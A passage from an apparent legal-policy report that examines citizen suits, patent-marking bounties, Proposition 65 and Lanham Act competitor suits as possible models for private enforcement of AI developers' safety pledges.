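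*A Cottage Industry* (National Law Review, 2026), which is critical of the groups that bring these suits, breaks down the payments in a settlement over polluted stormwater. Universal Molding, an aluminium manufacturer in Los Angeles County, agreed to pay $185,500 to the lawyers of the environmental group LA Waterkeeper, $100,000 for environmental projects and $40,000 to LA Waterkeeper for monitoring compliance. The company paid separately for improvements at its site, but the article does not give the cost of these.

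Plaintiffs in these cases receive no share of the recovery, so under the earlier rule, suing is worthwhile only if *pF* + *G* > *C*. Suppose a case costs $185,500 and a losing polluter repays all of it. A group with a 50% chance of winning can expect to lose $92,750, while a group with a 95% chance can expect to lose only $9,275. Clear proof from the polluter's own reports therefore partly replaces a bounty by raising the chance of winning. The group still needs some other gain, *G*, to cover the rest, such as a cleaner river, publicity or money for projects it supports.

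### Who sues, and where

Environmental groups filed fewer than ten suits a year against polluters before 1980. Filings grew in the early 1980s, when the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups began searching monitoring reports for violations.

Most plaintiffs under section 505 have been organisations that sue regularly. Gardner matched the EPA's records of 60-day notices to cases in federal court and found that 1,108 of 2,907 notices led to a suit. Well over half of the notices came from plaintiffs who sent more than one a year, and more than a third came from groups that sent at least 50 over ten years. Senator Philip Hart had described a different kind of plaintiff to Congress: people who watched algae spread in their lake and lacked only the legal means to act.

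These organisations do not always sue where pollution is worst. Gardner found more notices in California and Washington than their pollution would predict, and relatively few in Indiana, Louisiana and the Carolinas, despite very high discharges. After controlling for population, permits and politics, Gardner estimated that a county's chance of receiving at least one notice in a year rose from 3.8% in a state with 81 environmental groups to 5.5% in a state with 1,094. (Gardner calls this an increase of about 70%, but these figures work out to 45%.) The number of groups made no difference in the regions with the most conservative appeals judges.

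In *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*, Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) also found that citizen suits cluster in states with strong environmental programmes. They counted 170 Clean Water Act suits against private companies and individuals between 2001 and 2016, compared with about 10,500 federal and state enforcement actions. Their count is much lower than Gardner's partly because it leaves out suits against public bodies, such as cities that run sewage works. It also relies on Justice Department records, which Gardner considers incomplete. Both counts are small for a system with roughly 19,000 permitted facilities.

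Supporters often describe citizen suits as a backstop when the government won't enforce the law. Adelman and Glicksman (2020), in *Reevaluating Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice*, examined fifteen years of litigation under two environmental statutes and found little evidence that the suits serve this purpose. Gardner's results are more mixed. In states with many environmental groups, notices were more common where the EPA had identified fewer violations, which suggests that the groups filled some gaps. But experienced groups were more likely to follow a notice with a suit where the EPA had imposed more penalties. They may have reused the agency's evidence or thought its penalties were too low.

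Experienced groups filed suits after up to 56% of their notices, compared with about 32% for people who sent only one. They obtained a favourable judgment or a settlement in about half of their suits, compared with about 70% for one-time plaintiffs. Gardner attributes this to large groups taking riskier cases in the hope of establishing new legal rules. For them, a suit may be worthwhile even if it does little to change the factory being sued.

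### Inspections, fines and pollution

Citizen suits could embarrass regulators into working harder, or give them an excuse to do less. It is hard to tell which, because environmental groups and inspectors are both likely to focus on heavily polluted places. If places with more suits also have more inspections, pollution may explain both.

*Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) uses "judicial instruments" to isolate the effect of citizen suits on inspections and fines. An instrument here is a factor that changes how many suits people file but affects inspections and fines only through those suits. Differences between courts may qualify, because groups are more willing to sue before sympathetic judges, and regulators have no obvious reason to inspect more factories because of who the judges are. The method fails if courts affect regulators other than through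 citizen suits, for example if sympathetic judges also make it easier for regulators to win fines.

Langpap and Shimshack found that private suits led regulators to monitor polluters more but sanction them significantly less. An earlier theoretical model in Langpap's *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (2007) offers a reason for the drop in sanctions. In the model, a regulator uses its full powers when citizen suits threaten only a small penalty, and leaves more of the enforcement to citizens as that penalty rises.

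The effect on rivers depends on what replaced the missing sanctions. If a factory pays as much in a private settlement as it would have paid in an official fine, it has the same reason to comply and the government saves money. If settlements are smaller than the fines would have been, polluters have less reason to comply than before, even with more inspections.

None of this research measured the effect of citizen suits on pollution. Langpap and Shimshack studied what regulators did, Gardner studied who sued and who won, and Adelman and Reilly-Diakun counted cases. There is some reason to expect an effect, because official fines change behaviour. In a 2005 study of pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward estimated that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took notice. But those fines came from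 regulators, who inspect every mill in the state, and a private group with a small legal budget may deter other mills less.

A researcher could use the monitoring reports to properly test whether notices reduce discharges, by comparing factories that received a notice with similar factories that did not. The main difficulty is that groups send notices after bad months. A factory whose treatment equipment broke down in June would probably report lower discharges in September even if nobody had threatened to sue.

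### Easy cases and allied projects

Critics have long argued that environmental groups use section 505 for their own benefit. Barry Boyer and Errol Meidinger studied the first wave of suits in *Privatizing Regulatory Enforcement* (1985) and described how groups selected violations they could prove from the polluters' own reports. Michael Greve was harsher in *The Private Enforcement of Environmental Law* (1990), arguing that groups sued companies that could pay while neglecting worse public polluters, and that settlements had become a hidden subsidy for the environmental movement.

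The complaint that citizen suits target easy cases is only partly fair. A report showing too much zinc means that too much zinc went into the river, so the violation is more than the paperwork problem critics sometimes call it. A missing or late report is closer to paperwork, although without it nobody can tell what the factory discharged. A stronger objection is that how easy a violation is to prove is a poor guide to how much harm it does. A factory slightly over its limit may be easier to sue than one that discharges illegally without a permit and so files no reports.

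*The Diminished Need for Citizen Suits to Enforce the Clean Water Act* argues that citizen suits have become less necessary because permits already require polluters to collect and report data. But the EPA regularly identifies violations without seeking penalties, according to earlier research that Gardner cites.

The complaint about money is better founded, because both sides can gain by keeping settlement money out of the Treasury. A polluter facing a $300,000 penalty may prefer to spend $200,000 restoring a wetland. The group that sued would also prefer the restoration, especially if one of its allies will do the work. Gardner describes such payments as an informal substitute for the bounty Congress rejected.

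Settlements usually send the project money to an independent organisation, since a judge might object to a payment to the plaintiff. In California the recipient is often the Rose Foundation, a grant-making charity in Oakland. According to the National Law Review article, the foundation has given money to groups that bring these suits, including $85,000 to San Francisco Baykeeper and almost $200,000 to the California Sportfishing Protection Alliance in one year. The article does not show that the grants were a reward for suing, and a charity that funds clean-water work in California would support some of the same groups anyway. Still, a group that expects such grants has a reason to prefer a settlement with a large project payment over one with stricter limits on pollution.

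Defenders reply that a local project might help the damaged river, while a penalty paid to the Treasury does not. They can also point to the 45-day federal review, but it covers only settlements that a judge enters as a court order. According to the National Law Review article, many polluters settle confidentially after receiving a notice, before anyone files a suit. In Gardner's data, 1,799 notices never led to a suit, and the records do not show whether the polluter fixed the problem, paid the group or ignored the notice.

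In the Universal Molding settlement, 57% of the money went to the plaintiff's lawyers. A high share for lawyers is normal when the law lets plaintiffs recover little besides their costs. The settlement would still be a waste if the company's runoff was no cleaner afterwards, but the article gives no figures on that.

### Past violations and the fear of a polluted river

The Supreme Court has limited what citizen suits can achieve. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), two environmental groups sued a Virginia meat-packing company that had repeatedly exceeded its permit limits. The company had improved its treatment equipment, and its last reported violation came a few weeks before the groups sued. A trial judge imposed a penalty of $1,285,322.

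Appeals courts disagreed about whether citizens could sue over violations that had already stopped. *Citizen Suits and Civil Penalties Under the Clean Water Act*, published before the Supreme Court ruled, argued for a middle position between allowing such suits nearly always and almost never. In *Gwaltney*, the Court held that citizens cannot sue over wholly past violations, because the Act authorizes suits against a polluter "alleged to be in violation" and the 60-day notice would be pointless if a polluter that complied in time could still be sued. A plaintiff must therefore allege in good faith that the violations are continuing or likely to recur. The groups that sued eventually met this test for the company's nitrogen discharges but not for its chlorine, and the penalty fell to $289,822.

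The ruling gives polluters a strong reason to comply once they receive a notice, but less reason before then. A factory could postpone buying expensive equipment until a group sends a notice, then install it within 60 days and avoid a citizen suit. It would still risk a government penalty for the earlier violations.

The Court applied similar reasoning to missing reports in *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). A Chicago steel company had failed for years to file required reports on its hazardous chemicals, and filed them only after an environmental group gave notice that it intended to sue. The Court held that the group lacked standing, because penalties paid to the Treasury would not remedy a violation that was already over. Under a similar federal law for AI, a developer could probably avoid a suit by publishing an overdue safety report as soon as someone threatened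 to sue.

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) was more favourable to plaintiffs. Laidlaw ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina and exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first. The company drafted the state's complaint, paid the filing fee and settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge ruled that this was not diligent prosecution and let the citizen suit continue. The judge imposed a penalty of $405,800, though Laidlaw had gained about $1.1 million by not complying.

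The judge had also found no proof that the mercury harmed the river. The Supreme Court nevertheless held, by seven votes to two, that Friends of the Earth had standing. Some of the group's members lived near the river and had stopped swimming or fishing there because they reasonably feared the pollution, which the Court counted as an injury. Penalties could remedy that injury by deterring Laidlaw from further violations, even though the Treasury would receive the money. The Court added that a polluter cannot end a suit by complying after it is filed, unless the violations clearly could not happen again.

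Laidlaw exceeded its mercury limit 476 times before Friends of the Earth sued and 13 times afterward. A successful suit should produce this kind of drop, but the company had also promised the state that it would try to comply, and nobody compared its record with those of similar incinerators.

Under *Laidlaw*, a plaintiff can sue over a reasonable fear only if it changes how they use a particular place. Someone worried because an AI developer skipped a test of whether its model could help build biological weapons would not meet this condition, because the worry doesn't lead them to avoid any particular place.

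### The constitutional attack

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Laidlaw*, compared the plaintiff to a "self-appointed mini-EPA". Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the majority but wrote that citizen suits raised "difficult and fundamental" questions about the president's power to enforce the law. Defendants are now raising those questions in court, and Phillis (2026), in *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’*, counted four pending federal cases that challenge citizen suits. In one of them, Tennessee Riverkeeper, a local group that had already brought thirty Clean Water Act suits since 2010, is suing a Tennessee town accused of spilling sewage into a creek.

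The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the town, set out its argument in another of the group's cases, in the *TN Riverkeeper v. Luttrell PLF Memo in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It argued that a citizen plaintiff exercises executive power that belongs to the president, and does so continuously enough to need a formal appointment. Riverkeeper's many suits make the continuity claim more plausible than it was for a relator with a single case. But citizens suing under section 505 do so on their own behalf and must have an injury of their own, whereas relators pursue the government's claim.

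A greater weakness is the government's limited control over citizen suits. The Justice Department can have almost any qui tam suit dismissed, but section 505 gives it no such power. It can only intervene, object to a proposed settlement or prosecute the polluter itself. A case against xAI under the Clean Air Act, which has a similar citizen-suit provision, has tested whether the president needs more control. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accused xAI of running dozens of gas turbines for a data centre near Memphis without the required permits. The Justice Department intervened and asked the court to dismiss the suit, citing national security. According to Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, the government had never before sought to have a citizen suit against a private defendant dismissed in this way.

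In October 2026 Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department intervene but rejected its claim that it could end the suit (The Dispute Index, *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit*, 2026). On 30 October she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and concluded that the citizen-suit provision "does not violate Article II of the Constitution" (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, and higher courts may disagree with her on the Constitution. If the Supreme Court disagrees, Congress could not safely use section 505 as a model for suits over AI safety pledges.

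### A published measurement that proves the breach

Even without that risk, the model would be hard to copy. Coplan's *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* lists ease of proof and the monitoring rules among the factors that favour citizen suits under the Clean Water Act. A regulator sets the limit and specifies how to measure compliance, and the polluter must take the measurement and report it. A judge can usually establish a violation by comparing the reported figure with the limit, and some courts will not let the polluter escape liability by blaming an error in its own laboratory.

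AI developers also publish test results, but they seldom measure them against a limit set by someone else, and the results do not always show whether a model has crossed a threshold. xAI's honesty pledge came closest to a discharge permit, because it set a numerical limit. But xAI wrote the limit itself, so it could argue that the limit did not cover coding models, whereas a factory would find it much harder to argue that its permit did not cover one of its pipes.

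Better data might not be enough to produce suits. Congress expanded monitoring under the Clean Air Act in 1990 and allowed some penalties to fund environmental projects, but Gardner cites a later study that found no noticeable increase in citizen suits. Still, without a required measurement, a plaintiff may have no evidence on which to base a suit. A citizen can sue a factory that skips a required water sample because the gap in its reports is itself a permit violation, but outsiders may never find out that an AI developer skipped a test it promised to run.

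## Bounty suits by uninjured plaintiffs: false patent marking and Proposition 65

Citizen suits under the Clean Water Act pay no bounty, and the plaintiff must have been injured. Two other American laws have let uninjured people sue and keep part of the penalty. Until 2011, anyone could sue a company for putting a false patent number on its products and keep half the fine. Under California's Proposition 65, anyone can still sue a business for failing to warn people about toxic chemicals and keep a quarter of the penalty. Congress ended the patent suits less than two years after they became profitable, but Proposition 65 has lasted forty years and now leads to thousands of legal threats a year.

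*Qui Tam* (Doyle 2021) describes how English bounty laws of the fourteenth to sixteenth centuries created a class of informers who found forgotten statutes and threatened to sue under them unless their targets paid. The informers became so unpopular that Elizabeth I issued a proclamation in 1566 to protect them from angry crowds.

### A fine for every article

Manufacturers print patent numbers on their products partly because this lets them claim damages for the whole period of an infringement, as Faegre Drinker's *Recent False Marking Litigation Holds Lessons for Patent Holders* explains. The number also warns competitors not to copy the product. If the patent has expired or never covered the product, the warning is false, and a competitor may abandon a design it was free to use.

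US patent law has banned false marking since 1842. By 2009 the ban, in section 292, carried a fine of up to $500 for "every such offense" if the company meant to deceive the public. Anyone could bring a qui tam suit for the fine, keeping half and giving the rest to the government. But many judges treated a long run of false marking as a single offence. The law firm Benesch notes that recoveries were typically no more than a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, so few people had a reason to sue.

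A dispute over stilts for construction workers changed this. Forest Group sued a competitor, Bon Tool, for infringing its patent, and Bon Tool replied that Forest Group's own stilts did not match the patent printed on them. The trial judge agreed (Articola 2010, *The Forest Group Decision Has Led To A Great Rise*). Forest Group had known of the mismatch since losing a related case, and the judge fined it $500 for a single offence. On 28 December 2009 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled in *Forest Group v. Bon Tool* that the fine applied to each falsely marked article. The trial judge then fined Forest Group $180 for each of 38 stilts, or $6,840 in total.

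The ruling mattered far more for cheap goods. For a company that had sold a million falsely marked cup lids, the maximum fine rose from $500 to $500 million. The Federal Circuit said that judges could set the fine for such goods at a fraction of a penny each. Even at one cent a lid, the fine would be $10,000, and the plaintiff would keep $5,000. But a defendant could not predict the fine a judge would choose, so it had a reason to pay to settle.

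Berghammer and Rechtien (2010), in *False Patent Marking Cases Become the New Craze*, counted about 40 false-marking suits from 2000 to 2009 and more than 130 in the first four months of 2010. JMBM's *OC Litigation Newsletter Spring 2011* (2011) reported about 830 suits filed between January 2010 and mid-March 2011. About 60% of them were in the Eastern District of Texas, a court that patent plaintiffs favour.

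Money almost certainly caused the increase, rather than a sudden rise in mismarking. A trial judge had ruled in 2008 that marking a product with an expired patent could break the law. Docket Report (2010), a blog on patent litigation, counted only 13 suits over expired patents in the next 20 months. There were more than 100 in the three months after *Forest Group*.

### What the patent suits achieved

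Plaintiffs sued over kites, staplers, mascara and toilet plungers, according to CCBJ's *Federal Circuit Ignites Interest In False Patent Marking Lawsuits*. One patent lawyer sued the clothing company Brooks Brothers over bow ties marked with patents that had expired in the 1950s. Another, Matthew Pequignot, sued Solo Cup over more than 21 billion cup lids. The Federal Circuit remarked that the government's half of the maximum fine, about $5.4 trillion, would pay off 42% of the national debt. Pequignot lost because Solo had not meant to deceive anyone. It had followed its lawyers' advice to remove the expired patent numbers as its moulds wore out.

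Most defendants faced much smaller sums. Settlements seem to have typically been tens of thousands of dollars, far less than the cost of a patent trial, so settling could be cheaper even for a company that expected to win.

False marking can do harm. In Bon Tool's case, Forest Group was using its patent against a competitor. A small manufacturer without a patent lawyer might also avoid copying a product because of an expired number. But anyone can look up when a patent expires, and Brooks Brothers' old labels probably kept few bow-tie makers out of the market. Nobody seems to have tested whether competitors entered a market, or prices fell, after a company removed an old number. The suits may also have reduced useful information. JMBM describes manufacturers considering removing every patent number, including valid ones, to avoid being sued.

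The government also had little control over the suits. Section 292 did not give the Justice Department a sealed period to investigate or the power to have weak cases dismissed, as the False Claims Act does. In February 2011 a federal judge in Ohio held the bounty provision unconstitutional for this reason. The next month the Federal Circuit made weak suits harder to bring by requiring plaintiffs to allege specific facts suggesting an intent to deceive.

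Congress was already considering a stricter remedy. Finnegan's *False Marking* (2010) reported bills in both houses within four months of *Forest Group*, and Foley's *Forest Group Decision Has Led To Great Rise In Patent Marking Lawsuits* (2010) noted that the pending reform would exclude plaintiffs without a competitive injury. The America Invents Act of September 2011 adopted that rule. Only the government can now sue for the $500 fine, and a competitor can recover only compensation for its own injury. The Act also stopped treating an expired patent number as a violation if the patent had once covered the product, and it applied these changes to pending suits. Congress evidently thought most of the conduct behind the lawsuits was not worth punishing.

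### How Proposition 65 works

California voters approved Proposition 65 in November 1986. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to give a "clear and reasonable" warning before knowingly exposing anyone to a chemical on a state list. The list contains about 900 chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, and the duty to warn begins a year after the state adds a chemical. Businesses may keep using a listed chemical, and they don't have to warn anyone if exposure is low enough. For a carcinogen, the threshold is one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. In court the business must prove that it stayed below the threshold, which makes suits much easier for plaintiffs to win.

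Before suing, a private plaintiff must send a 60-day notice to the business, the state attorney general and local prosecutors. Under the enforcement rules reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026), a notice about a missing warning must include a certificate of merit. In it, the plaintiff or their lawyer states that a qualified expert has reviewed data on the exposure and that there is a reasonable case. The attorney general receives the supporting evidence and must tell both sides if the case has no merit. If a public prosecutor takes up the violation, the private plaintiff can't sue over it.

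The attorney general's opinion does not decide the case, but it can deter plaintiffs from suing. Polsky (2017), who had worked on the attorney general's enforcement team, testified in *Proposition 65* that plaintiffs typically dropped a planned suit when the office told them it lacked merit.

A court can order the business to comply and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. The plaintiff keeps 25% of the penalty, and the state agency that maintains the list receives the rest. As Polsky explains, each sale of a product might count as a violation, so a company that sold 1,000 mugs without a warning could face a maximum penalty of $2.5 million. A per-sale penalty resembles the per-article fine in *Forest Group*, except that the judge must consider factors such as the severity of the violation and the penalty's economic effect on the business.

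A judge must approve any settlement reached after a suit begins, and the attorney general can object to its terms. If the parties settle after the notice but before a suit, the plaintiff must report the terms to the attorney general but doesn't need a judge's approval.

### Thousands of notices and who gets paid

*The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020) cites about 22,000 notices and 5,000 suits in Proposition 65's first thirty years, or roughly 730 notices a year. The pace has since increased. Private enforcers sent more than 5,000 notices in 2025, according to the National Law Review's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026), and more than 2,600 in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026).

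The bounty is often a small part of the money. The California Attorney General's *60 Day Notice 2024-02224* records a settlement with Consumer Advocacy Group, an organisation that sues regularly under the law. The defendants agreed to pay $95,000:

| Payment | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's lawyers' fees and costs | $76,000 | 80% |
| Civil penalty | $10,860 | 11% |
| Payment to the group in place of a further penalty | $8,140 | 9% |

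The group's quarter of the penalty would be $2,715. Nearly all the incentive to sue came from the repaid legal fees (*F* in the earlier rule for when a plaintiff sues) rather than the bounty (*sR*), so cutting the bounty from 25% to zero would have made little difference to the lawyers.

The split was not unusual. In 2018 businesses paid about $35 million in private settlements under the law, and more than three quarters went to legal fees and costs. The California Attorney General's *Annual Settlement Reports* page lists yearly summaries only up to 2019, so it gives no totals for the recent years with so many notices.

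Public enforcement can divide the money between penalties and fees differently. Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026) reports that Jayone, a seafood seller, agreed in a settlement with the attorney general to pay $30,000 in penalties and $35,000 in fees. Penalties made up 46% of the money, compared with 11% in the Consumer Advocacy Group settlement. Two settlements are too few to show a general difference, and legal fees may be well spent if the case made the food safer.

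Blue Water Cosaint, a private enforcer, settled with the tuna company Bumble Bee on terms that, in the attorney general's view, let customers' exposure to mercury rise without a warning. The judge approved the settlement anyway. The California Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026), an analysis prepared for legislators, lists this among four settlements to which the attorney general objected. Judges approved three of them. In one, over propane tanks, the attorney general had argued that the warnings would never reach consumers. In another, the judge approved legal fees that had at first appeared "excessive". These are only examples, so they don't show how often objections succeed, but they do show that an official who can only object will sometimes lose.

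In the fourth settlement, with Amazon, the judge agreed with the attorney general that the legal fees were too high but could only accept or reject the agreement as a whole. The rest of the settlement therefore had to wait while the parties renegotiated the fees.

California changed these rules in September 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to none. The new law requires a judge to find that a settlement provides a public benefit, and the judge can approve the other terms while considering the fees separately. The law presumes a benefit if the settlement reduces exposure or requires a warning that the business had not given before. This presumption may weaken the reform, since a settlement could qualify by requiring a useless warning.

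### Whether exposure to chemicals fell

Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for Proposition 65's effect on people's bodies by measuring 37 chemicals or their traces in blood and urine samples from a national health survey between 1999 and 2016. California had listed 11 of the chemicals before that period and added 11 more during it. The other 15 were unlisted throughout, though the state listed four of them later.

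For the 11 chemicals listed during the period, Knox and colleagues used a difference-in-differences model. It compares the change in exposure among Californians after a listing with the change among other Americans, adjusting for characteristics such as age, sex and income. If Proposition 65 had protected only Californians, their exposure should have fallen more than other Americans' did.

Average levels of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics and can linings, were about a third lower in California after its 2013 Proposition 65 listing than before, and almost 40% lower elsewhere. The difference between the two declines was not statistically significant, and the same was true of the other ten chemicals.

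One plausible explanation is that the law had little effect. Another is that manufacturers changed the products they sold everywhere, in which case people in other states benefited too and are no longer a useful comparison group. A before-and-after comparison can't show which explanation is right, because levels of many chemicals fell whether or not California had listed them. For example, levels of parabens, preservatives that many consumer groups had campaigned against, fell even though California never listed them.

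The best evidence that listing mattered comes from comparing similar chemicals. Median BPA levels fell by 15% between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 surveys, while levels of bisphenol S (BPS), an unlisted substitute, rose by 20%. Exposure to DEHP, which softens plastic, fell after its 2003 listing, while exposure to its substitute DiNP rose. California listed DiNP in 2013, and its median level then fell by 65% between the last two surveys. A general decline in chemical use would not produce this pattern, but other governments and campaign groups were also targeting some of these chemicals.

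Substitution also reduces the health benefit. California later listed BPS, a substitute for BPA, but businesses have faced penalties for missing BPS warnings only since the end of 2024, more than a decade after the state first listed BPA.

Interviews support the idea that manufacturers changed products nationwide. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) summarises 32 interviews with business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. Of those interviewed, 78% said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products, and 63% of the manufacturers said it also drove changes to products sold outside California. The main reason was that companies hated putting cancer warnings on their products. These are managers' own accounts, from big firms that can afford to change suppliers, and they do not measure how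 much exposure fell.

Neither study separates the effect of private suits from that of the list. A company might drop a chemical because it fears a suit, because customers would avoid the label, or because the listing alerted it to the danger. The exposure study also got part of its funding from payments that private litigants had directed to Silent Spring Institute in place of penalties, as the institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* discloses.

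Individual cases show more clearly what suits can do. Knox and colleagues report that after California listed DEHP, several companies settled highly publicised suits by agreeing to remove it from products. Polsky and Schwarzman trace state and federal limits on toxic metals in jewellery partly to Proposition 65 litigation. They describe their article as "inherently and intentionally lopsided" because it collects the law's benefits without weighing its costs.

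### Warnings nobody needs

Businesses face no penalty for giving an unnecessary Proposition 65 warning but may be sued for omitting a required one, so cautious businesses warn too much. California drivers grew used to signs saying that a parking garage contained chemicals known to cause cancer, with no advice on what to do about it. Polsky traces the vague wording to a 1988 rule, which businesses had negotiated with the state to get a standard text that would protect them from suits. Since 2018 the standard warning for consumer products has had to name at least one chemical, but the rules also allowed a short version on the product itself that named none.

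Some suits have demanded warnings that were misleading or unjustified. Plaintiffs filed more than 100 suits in 2025 over diethanolamine (DEA), an ingredient in cosmetics. In June 2026 the attorney general conceded, in a case brought by a cosmetics trade group, that requiring cancer warnings for DEA violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In a separate case, a federal judge ruled in 2025 against warnings about acrylamide, which forms when people fry or roast starchy food. The National Law Review's *Your Proposition 65 2025 "Wrapped"* (2026) reports that the judge found no scientific consensus that acrylamide in food is dangerous and barred both the state and private enforcers from demanding the warnings. The attorney general appealed. A certificate of merit would not have stopped these suits, because it supports only the claim that people were exposed to a listed chemical,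 not the chemical's place on the list.

Regular plaintiffs also tend to choose targets for convenience. Polsky, who defends the law, says enforcers focus on the few chemicals that are easiest to test for, so some industries get "unduly hammered" while others escape. BPS accounted for almost a fifth of the notices in 2025, and two enforcers have sued hundreds of companies over it, mostly for receipts and labels. Aflatoxins, poisons that fungi produce in food, had been on the list since the 1980s, but nobody sent a notice about them until August 2025. About 60 more notices followed in 2026.

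Even so, a campaign against many companies may be the best way to change a product that a whole industry uses. Greenberg Traurig reports that an industry-wide agreement on BPS in receipts is almost final. If it replaces BPS with something safer, the two enforcers will have achieved more than they would have through a long series of suits against individual shops. But the industry could instead switch to another untested bisphenol, as it did when it replaced BPA with BPS.

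California has removed the reward for some of the easiest cases. Under a 2013 amendment, a business that commits one of a few common violations, such as failing to post a warning about alcohol in a restaurant, can avoid a suit by correcting the problem within 14 days and paying a fixed penalty, originally $500. The plaintiff then can't recover legal fees. One enforcer nevertheless sent 143 notices to restaurants in Santa Monica in 2024, and the National Law Review reports that five ended in payments of $500. The enforcer's quarter of each payment would be $125, which would hardly cover the work of preparing a notice.

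### Why one bounty survived

Both laws made minor breaches easy to find. A plaintiff could compare a patent number with a public record of expiry dates, or buy a product and send it to a laboratory. Both also set maximum penalties so far above the likely award that a defendant might settle even a weak case. More importantly, the laws differed in how much the public gained when a company complied. Removing an expired patent number from a cup lid changed almost nothing, whereas taking lead out of children's jewellery could prevent serious harm. Many Proposition 65 cases are trivial too, but the law's defenders can point to valuable ones. A law that fined an AI developer for every user of a model whose safety report was a week late would be more like the patent rule.

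Public screening also helped Proposition 65. The attorney general sees each notice before a suit can begin, and has used problems in individual settlements to argue for narrower reforms. Critics of false-marking suits had no comparable official to complain to, so Congress was the obvious place to seek relief. But screening has limits. The attorney general's office receives 5,000 notices a year, or about 20 every working day, and the flood of DEA suits continued until the First Amendment case settled the dispute.

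Proposition 65 is also much harder to repeal than the patent bounty, which an ordinary majority in Congress could end. Because voters enacted Proposition 65, California's legislature can amend it only by a two-thirds vote and only to further its purposes. Several bills to restrict private plaintiffs died in committee, and a 2020 proposal in Congress to override the law did not pass. Voters could still repeal it, just as they ended suits by uninjured plaintiffs under the state's Unfair Competition Law in 2004. The law's survival is some evidence that Californians value it, but it also partly reflects the protection its drafters wrote into it.

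## Competitors who sue over false advertising

A company that loses customers to a rival's false claim can sue in the United States under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. It sues over its own injury, whereas the bounty hunters in patent and Proposition 65 cases could sue without having been harmed. Germany goes further and leaves most enforcement of unfair competition law to companies and their associations.

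### What a rival knows and what it gains

An AI developer is better placed than almost anyone to challenge another developer's safety claims. Its staff run the same kinds of tests, it can usually test a rival's model on the day of release, and it can afford years of litigation. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the Supreme Court let a pomegranate-juice maker sue over the label of a Coca-Cola "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice. The Court reasoned that competitors may detect unfair practices sooner and more accurately than regulators.

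But a company also benefits when its rival's costs rise, whether or not the rival did anything wrong. Snyder and Kauper (1991) explain in *Misuse of the Antitrust Laws* that the demand left for one firm is whatever customers want minus what its rivals supply. If customers want 100,000 subscriptions at the current price and rivals supply 70,000, the firm can sell 30,000. If a lawsuit delays a rival's launch and cuts that supply to 60,000, the firm can sell 40,000 or raise its price. In the earlier rule for when a plaintiff sues, this gain is part of *G*, the payoff that does not depend on winning.

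*Strategic Abuse of the Antitrust Laws* lists seven strategic uses of antitrust suits, including extorting money from a successful rival, keeping a new rival out of the market and responding to an existing lawsuit. These uses are possible partly because an antitrust suit costs more to defend than to bring.

### A claim that one model is the safest

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act bans false advertising, but no government agency directly enforces it, as the American Bar Association's *Competitor Advertising Challenges* explains. Consumers cannot sue under it. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited these suits to plaintiffs whose sales or commercial reputation suffered because of the false statement.

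Suppose a developer called Alder sells a chatbot to hospitals and advertises it as "the safest model in the world". Its competitor Birch has just lost a $40 million hospital contract to Alder and believes the claim is false.

Birch must first identify a statement of fact, and Alder will reply that its slogan is puffery. Courts treat an exaggeration as puffery if no reasonable buyer would believe it. Aaron Hall's law firm page *False Advertising Under the Lanham Act* also quotes a federal appeals court that required a "specific and measurable claim" and found that the slogan "America's Favorite Pasta" did not make one. Alder's slogan is probably puffery too, because there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is.

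Birch would have a better case if the advertisement added that Alder's model gives dangerous medical advice half as often as Birch's, because a court can check that claim. The comparison might also turn the slogan into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), an appeals court held that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became a statement of fact when Papa John's used it with advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough.

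The statement must also be false or misleading. Beebe (2016), in *Trademark Law*, distinguishes literal falsity from falsity by necessary implication, where the words support only one conclusion and that conclusion is untrue. In one of the book's leading cases, a DirecTV advertisement had William Shatner, as Captain Kirk, praise its high-definition picture and call settling for cable "illogical". The court held that this necessarily implied a better picture than cable's, which was untrue. Courts presume that both kinds of false statement deceived people. If Alder's statement is literally true but misleading, Birch has to show that it misled buyers.

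Showing that an advertisement misled buyers usually requires a survey. Birch could show the advertisement to one group of hospital buyers and a version without the disputed line to another. If 45% of the first group and 15% of the second came away with the false belief, Birch could estimate that the line misled 30% of the buyers who saw it.

Birch's task is easier if Alder wrote that "tests show" its model is safer. Birch then has to prove only that the tests do not support the claim, not which model is safer. The tests might not support it if, for instance, Alder used 200 questions in English and an outdated version of Birch's model.

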